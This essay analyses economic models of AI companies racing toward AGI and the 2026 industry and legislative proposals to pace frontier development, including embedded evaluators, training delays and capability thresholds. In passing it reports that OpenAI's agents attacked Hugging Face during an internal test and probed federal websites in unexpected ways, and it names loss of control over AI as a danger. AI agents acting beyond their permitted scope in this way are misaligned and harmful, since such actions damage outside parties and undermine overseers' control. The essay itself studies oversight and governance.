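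In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that better monitoring of a rival can at first prevent companies from stopping early, before monitoring becomes fast enough to support an early stop again. In their model, a company that stops can't restart, so each would like the other to stop first. With faster detection, a company loses less by continuing until its rival has definitely stopped, but if both companies do this, neither stops.

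Trust also matters in this model, because each company thinks its rival might be a type that never stops. With little trust, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race to disaster. With high trust, the chance that two rational companies race forever is very small.

Gan considers what would happen if every company published all its capability research immediately. None could get ahead, so companies acting in their own interest would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Real open-source releases are much less complete, because they usually arrive late and companies keep some research private. Foreign rivals can also read whatever companies publish.

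### The size of the competitive motive

Gan also estimates how much of the pressure to race comes from competition. The model puts three competing companies into the same 18-month scenario that Gan used for a single laboratory. Each company will accept another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard over the whole period by enough. For a racing company, the required reduction is about 8.3% a month, and it has three parts.

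| Part of the motive | Size, per month | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | 0.25% | Later profits are worth less |
| Shared hazard | 0.50% | Each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds |
| Contest | 7.5% | Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning the market |

A common rule for all three companies would require a reduction of only 0.25%, because the prize would still go to one of them however slowly they moved. Under that rule they would take 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%.

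The contest looks dominant partly because of how Gan calibrated the model. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, then set the contest's strength to make that choice rational. The 7.5% is therefore whatever the other two motives don't explain, and nobody has measured it at a real company. If managers privately think catastrophe is much less likely than 75%, they might race just as hard for a smaller prize.

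The contest's share also depends on the order in which Gan removes the causes. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it when companies already count all the danger that their own research adds closes only 39%. The two orders average 65%, but that average falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. Competition for the market is probably a large part of the motive, but Gan's figures don't show that it is nearly the whole motive.

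One company that slows down alone can still reduce the risk substantially, though much less than a common rule would. If one of the three slows to the pace the rule would set, the other two cut the share of compute they use for research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve.

### More companies and fewer precautions

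Adding competitors speeds up the race in Gan's model. Two companies would spend 11% of their compute on capability research, three would spend 50%, and four would spend 95%, the most the model allows. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two companies to 75% with three and 81% with four. In these figures, each new company brings its own compute.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead assumes that the companies share a fixed pool of resources. It also finds that having more companies increases the danger, because each puts more of its share into speed and less into safety. Above a certain number of companies, all of them keep racing even though each expects that reaching AGI would leave it worse off.

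Racing at an expected loss can be rational if letting a rival be first is worse. Suppose a company values its own safe success at 100, a rival's safe success at 0 and a disaster at −400, and whoever builds the technology first has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Being first has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400 = −50, while letting a rival be first has an expected value of −120. The company would prefer that nobody built the technology, but if somebody will, it would rather be first. Dziuda gave the same explanation to the University of Chicago's public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), saying that companies race at a loss "because other firms are racing".

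The calculation changes if joining the race makes it more dangerous. With an even chance of winning, the company should join only if the chance of disaster after it enters is no more than about 38%. Managers who say the race will happen with or without them leave out this effect.

The same reasoning explains why a company might sincerely ask for regulation while investing heavily in speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that mergers make the race safer in some conditions. Giving each company more resources always speeds up AGI, but its effect on the risk of disaster depends on how many companies there are. If there are only a few, they may spend some of the extra money on safety.

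### What a capability forecast changes

Forecasts affect how much a company expects to gain from winning and how dangerous it expects racing to be. A manager who expects recursive self-improvement may think the first company to achieve it will keep its lead permanently. In Gan's model, making the contest twice as decisive raises research from 50% to 95% of compute, while making it half as decisive cuts research to 8%.

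The same manager may also think that self-improving AI is very dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, raising the hazard from 15% to 25% makes permanent racing irrational in the earlier example. But if α also rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and β from 0.2 to 0.4, companies gain more from their own progress and lose more from their rival's. The upper cutoff then rises from 20% to 30%, so permanent racing is possible again at a hazard of 25%. A more ambitious forecast can therefore keep companies racing even when it makes them much more afraid.

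A company also has to consider its rival's forecast. If one company puts the hazard at 15% and its rival puts it at 5%, the rival will race, and the worried company's best response in the original example is to race too. Evidence of danger does more to slow a race if it convinces the least worried competitor. A company that keeps such evidence secret to protect its lead may therefore prolong a race it wants to leave.

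### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against a country's own interests, even if it wins. Much of their argument also applies to companies.

One argument for slowing down is that AI poses several separate dangers. It could escape human control, help someone seize power, provoke a war, change society faster than people can adapt, or gradually take over decisions because everyone finds it convenient. If these five dangers are independent and each has a 5% chance of occurring, there is a 23% chance that at least one occurs. Solving the technical problem of alignment would remove only the danger of misaligned AI taking control, leaving a 19% chance. Laws and treaties could reduce the remaining dangers, but they take time, and a race shortens the time available.

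Racing also makes safety research less useful. A test for dangerous behaviour has little value if competition prevents the company from stopping when a model fails it. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

Winning the race may also be worth less than supporters of racing think. A slight lead might not be enough to dominate rivals, who can steal a model or copy much of what it does. Rapid self-improvement might create a larger lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI.

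For these reasons, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of racing together from 2 to 1 and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but with these numbers it is still never worse than waiting. If the rival waits, both choices give 3. If the rival races, racing gives 1 and waiting gives 0. Even a company that is 90% sure its rival will wait can expect 2.8 from racing and 2.7 from waiting.

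Their conclusion therefore also depends on the claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race. Suppose the rival has a 60% chance of waiting if the company waits, but only a 30% chance if it races. Waiting is then worth 1.8 and racing 1.6. If racing lowers the rival's chance of waiting only to 50%, racing is worth 2.0 and is again the better choice. The case against racing is stronger when a company has more influence over its rivals.

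In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought no real race to AGI had begun, so one country could still avoid starting it. AI companies in late 2026 can't make the same argument, since they already compete openly. It is too late for any of them to prevent the race, but one might still slow it, as in Gan's model.

Companies often add that China will build the technology if they don't. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that an American race could provoke it to start. They warn that in such a race a rival could overtake the United States, the competition could lead to war, or people could lose control of AI. A philosophy teacher also disputes the companies' argument in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The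 post lets readers enter their own estimates of the danger, which is sensible because those estimates determine which payoff table applies.

### How well the models fit real companies

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both companies know where the safety threshold is, but real companies don't. METR and Anthropic could not say with confidence whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold in July. Two honest companies might put the threshold a year apart, so that one thought it was pacing itself while the other thought it was racing. If each had threatened to race forever after any violation, this misunderstanding would end their restraint.

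In the version of the model with hidden capabilities, an AI system creates danger only after its company deploys it. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so secrecy can be more dangerous than the model implies.

The models also leave out smaller accidents that hurt mainly the company responsible. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack without waiting for its competitors. Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits that a disaster would destroy, and note that companies would find pacing easier if they also cared about harm to everyone else. But the companies in their model lose only growth when they slow down, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI also have large compute bills to pay.

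A short lead may be worth less than the companies think. OpenAI reported that it might have a model with comparable cyber abilities four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the contest is as strong as Gan assumes, a four-month lead over two level rivals raises a company's chance of winning the market from 33% to only 40%, while a year's lead would raise it to 55%. If leads usually last a few months, fear of losing one is a poor reason to skip a month of testing, unless automated research makes leads grow.

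The law may also discourage companies from slowing down together. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that antitrust regulators might object to companies that cooperate on safety, particularly if they agree to limit what they produce. Even a groundless fear of prosecution could prevent an agreement that would benefit everyone. OpenAI's charter offers another way out of a race by promising that the company will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first and will help it instead. But OpenAI decides which projects qualify, so a rival can't rely on the promise.

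All of these models except *Racing to Ruin* also assume that companies always act rationally. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave by having 338 participants play a race game in pairs. In each round, a player could move 1 step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. Unsafe moves had a higher immediate payoff but increased the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

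Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. The players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. In a later, exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so. In the fullest versions of the analysis, this raised the odds by 80% to 90%.

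The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Falling behind had a statistically significant effect in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Players also risked only their own winnings, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to a shared danger.

Google's rush to release Bard after ChatGPT fits the idea that companies hurry when they fall behind, but OpenAI's delay of Astra does not. A company under competitive pressure can evidently wait a few weeks after a serious incident, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet waited long enough to lose its place to a competitor.

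## Proposals by the companies to slow down together

Amodei said in January 2026 that he would prefer a joint pause, but he did not expect one. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published that month, he called substantially slowing AI untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on if companies in democracies held back. He thought AI could be slowed only slightly. Democracies could deny those countries advanced chips and use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. On 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he told the whole industry to slow down.

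### What changed during 2026

By June, Anthropic had said it would spend the coming months bringing governments, researchers and rival companies together to find out whether a coordinated slowdown could work, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. One critic, the computing professor Mark Riedl, accused the big companies of "jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train".

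In September Amodei gave two reasons for going further. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He thought a more capable swarm of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, so he wanted every company to act as if its own agents had carried out the attack.

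METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which supports the first reason. The second rests on a single serious incident, though investigators examined it closely. Both explain why slowing down had become more valuable, but neither answers Amodei's own objection from January that others would carry on. He tried to address this objection with a three-step plan.

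First, each frontier AI company would accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. They would check that the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this step regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

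Amodei did not insist on this order, but the evaluators matter to the other steps because a company has little reason to respect a limit if it cannot tell whether its rivals do. Evaluators do not slow anything down by themselves, so the only step Anthropic could take alone was the one that slowed it least.

### The November proposals for a law

Amodei proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November. Parekh describes them in detail and notes that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

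| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A company assesses each frontier model when it starts training it or using it internally, and discloses serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | A government agency, or testers it licenses, checks for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and the government can block a release or a training run |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access check that safety practices work as the company describes |
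| Speed limit | A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one |
| Pacing | An agency blocks the training or release of a model that passes a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security |

In January, Amodei wanted only limited rules until there was stronger evidence of danger. Under these principles, a government could stop a company from training a model at all. Parekh calls this close to a licence to train and considers it the most far-reaching idea in the essay.

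In September Amodei had also considered limiting the compute that companies use for capability research. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, while a limit on compute slows a careful company as much as a careless one.

The speed limit would have a small effect at first and a larger one if AI R&D automation increased rapidly. While a company waits, it can still do research with its previous model, so it loses only the extra speed the new one would provide. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *d* days delays progress by *d*(1 − 1/*s*) days.

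| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

A 90-day wait would also limit a company to about four rounds of self-improvement a year, however fast its models became. The weak point is the phrase "significantly more capable". If it meant 10% better, a company could roughly double a model's capability through eight successive improvements of 9% without having to wait. To prevent this, the law would have to compare each model with the last one that had waited.

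Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with him on both points.

### What Anthropic says it has done

Amodei also listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. Parekh reports that he calls them experiments rather than permanent commitments.

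Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable, though staff can use it for safety and security work during that time. The wait is far shorter than the one Amodei wants in law, and if the new model made research 20% faster, waiting would delay progress by only about two days. Its main value may be giving staff a fixed period to find faults before they rely on the model.

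Anthropic has also put off its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the company decided that the next generation required better alignment and security "than we had at that time". He said that no incident had prompted the decision.

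Anthropic has already moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capability researchers. It has put its most sensitive models on restricted computers and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that customers can still use all of Anthropic's current models.

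Moving senior researchers probably sets the company back the most of these steps, because it cannot easily make up for their absence later. Anthropic loses some revenue by pausing releases, but it can still use a new model itself after the 14 days.

The company's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement, after falling below the offer price of $83 the week before. A single morning's trading is weak evidence against the common assumption that shareholders will always resist a delay.

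### What other leaders endorsed

Shortly before Amodei's September essay, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). OpenAI was also short of compute. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company in that position loses less by postponing a training run, because it can use the chips to serve customers.

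Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all agreed with Amodei within hours of the essay. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, did not. Parekh says that Washington then called the idea a hoax. Agreeing was easy, since it did not oblige any of the leaders to admit an evaluator or delay a model. Some companies went a little further by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

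OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made a more specific case on 6 September in his essay *An Alien Mind*. The Next Web reported that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety standards. He wanted auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce those standards, and regulators to make companies publish their progress toward recursive self-improvement. In Mowshowitz's (2026) summary, Pachocki's position is that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own when it has to, but cannot solve the problem alone.

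In November Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits to their models' capabilities, and not pass them until they understand the models' behaviour and can monitor it better. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should apply. Companies could therefore all accept the proposal and still disagree about whether any of them had to slow down.

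Altman told the United Nations Security Council that developers should put off training a model unless they could make an "extremely strong case" for human control, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026). Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay. It proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, 2026). The limits could loosen as safety techniques and people's own abilities improved.

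Parekh notes that Altman and Brockman specify no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. They therefore left out the part of Pachocki's September proposal that would have bound OpenAI. Amodei's legislative plan has attracted less support than his general call to slow down. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says the plan met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

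### Whether the leading company should set the pace

The political scientist Dave Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Amodei's company was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. In a shorter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. He also rejects the comparison between METR and bank supervisors, because banks obey supervisors who can call on serious government penalties.

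Amodei's November proposals partly answer Karpf's criticism, since they would let a government agency block a training run. But Congress has not passed such a law, and until it does, Anthropic can end its voluntary measures at any time. The criticism is still valid for everything the company has done so far. It is less convincing as a reason to reject the measures, because a company with a conflict of interest can still delay a model.

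Others suspect that a slowdown would protect the companies already in the lead. Trent (2026) says in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that the word "frontier" "functions like a moat" and that existential risk serves as marketing for Anthropic. Amodei can reply that his rules would not apply to smaller companies until they approached the frontier.

The two kinds of limit that he and others have discussed would affect rivals differently, though. Suppose a company is four months ahead. If everyone has to develop at half speed, its closest rival needs eight months to reach the leader's current position, so the rule doubles the lead. A fixed capability threshold would shrink the lead, because rivals could catch up while the leader waits. This is another argument for the thresholds that Amodei now prefers, provided that the agency requires the same evidence from everyone and a new company can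 afford to produce it.

### Competition law

The antitrust problems that a joint slowdown would raise depend on its form. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper from GovAI, considers four ways for companies to stop work after tests reveal dangerous capabilities. They could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree with each other to pause, hire a single auditor and all pause if any model fails, or follow a law that requires them to pause. The paper finds the idea promising but names antitrust law as a particular obstacle.

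A collective agreement carries the most obvious legal risk, and it is close to what Amodei wanted from companies in September. By November he was asking mainly for legislation, which would make a private agreement unnecessary. A company can also slow down alone, as Anthropic did with its training run. The antitrust risk is real, but it doesn't explain why a company that wants to slow down has not done so at all.

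### China and the size of the lead

Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of that size. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills to tighten controls on chips.

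This works for a delay of six weeks. But the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September would use up the entire lead unless export controls slowed China by a similar amount or China agreed to slow down too. His larger goal therefore depends on the step that American companies can influence least. The two governments have so far agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help them build trust but does not limit training.

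### What embedded evaluators can verify

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, using its equipment and internal tools. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm, and has held early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

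Access for an embedded team is a clear improvement on what METR had before, because the team can look for problems that the company did not think to mention. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 for a report published on 1 September, it relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR could also test the model directly for ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

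Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks METR has too few people, and objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

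METR's public disagreement with Anthropic partly answers the charge that it lacks independence. In November, METR said that Anthropic might plausibly have crossed its own early-warning threshold by July, although the company had concluded that it had not. But METR has no answer to the point about authority. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they assess, yet METR's team needs Anthropic's permission to enter the building, and Anthropic can still require redactions.

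Evaluators at one company also cannot tell its managers whether to trust another company. Rivals would need teams with similar access that report each company's pace in a comparable form without revealing its methods. Verification in China would be even more difficult. Inspectors might be able to count the chips in a data centre, but it would be much harder to tell what researchers were doing with them.

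### Words and conduct since September

| Company | What its leaders said | What it had done by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It would accept embedded evaluators, and the industry must slow down | Admitted METR, delayed a training run, began a 14-day wait and paused general releases; also completed a record share sale and published a safety assessment of a new model, Mythos 5.2 |
| OpenAI | It was open to slowing down with others and would hold back when necessary | Paused training of its latest models in September and published a measure of its progress; also released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November |
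| Google DeepMind | Hassabis agreed with Amodei | Its parent company released four models in seven weeks |

Anthropic carried out its one firm promise from September within about a month. It did considerably more in November, but its delay is still under way, and nobody yet knows whether the company will keep to it under pressure.

OpenAI had been slowing some of its work before either of Amodei's essays. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described its pause in August, and it stopped training its latest models again in late September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways while searching federal websites. The company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had added safeguards, and that it expected to have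 to pause again. Both pauses followed incidents, whereas Anthropic says its delay did not, but OpenAI still delayed its work without waiting for competitors to agree.

A pause can also slow a company less than it appears to. The Next Web reports that when OpenAI restricted Astra in August, the computing power allocated to models of that class fell 59.2% in a week, but the allocation to other models rose 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the loss. By those figures, the total fell by only about 2%. The pause worked as intended if researchers used the freed chips for safety, but if they used them to improve other models, much of the capability work continued.

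### Better measures than the number of releases

Google's conduct seems to contradict its words most clearly. The company released four models in seven weeks that autumn, all after Hassabis had agreed that the industry should slow down.

But a new model may be far more capable than those already on sale, or it may be no more capable and only cheaper to run, and a count of releases gives both the same weight. The count also lags behind decisions about training, since a company that stopped training today could keep releasing finished models for some time.

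The count can mislead in the other direction too. Anthropic has paused general releases, but its researchers can keep improving models that the public never sees. These measures would show more about the pace of development:

| Measure | What it would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the best internal model on the same tests at regular dates | Progress that outsiders cannot see | A company can train its models for the tests |
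| Growth in effective compute | Gains from better algorithms as well as more chips | Companies keep their algorithms secret |
| Perplexity on the same unseen text | Progress in pretraining | It misses most gains from later training |
| Share of compute and staff working on capabilities | Whether the company has changed its priorities | Some research improves both safety and capability |

Pachocki wants companies to use perplexity as a common measure of how well their models predict the next piece of text. A model that typically gives the correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI published a figure of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that its latest models score below 0.8. Ordinary perplexity cannot be below 1, so these figures must be on a different scale. Companies would have to agree on that scale and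 on the test text before they could compare their models.

A company can publish a model's perplexity without revealing how it trained the model. But two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in what they can do, because later training teaches them to write software or work as agents. A limit based on perplexity alone would encourage companies to put more effort into that later training. Pachocki rightly proposes using other measurements as well.

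The best existing measure of a company's pace is METR's estimate for Anthropic, because it includes internal models and compares the current rate with an earlier one. If Anthropic is now moving twice as fast as it used to, it would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as before, even if it lost six weeks of progress. Amodei wrote that progress would "still seem fast". The delayed model will not finish training until 2027, so any slowdown from the delay will not show up in test scores before then. METR would have to repeat its assessment then, and make similar ones at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to find out whether the companies had slowed down or had only released less.
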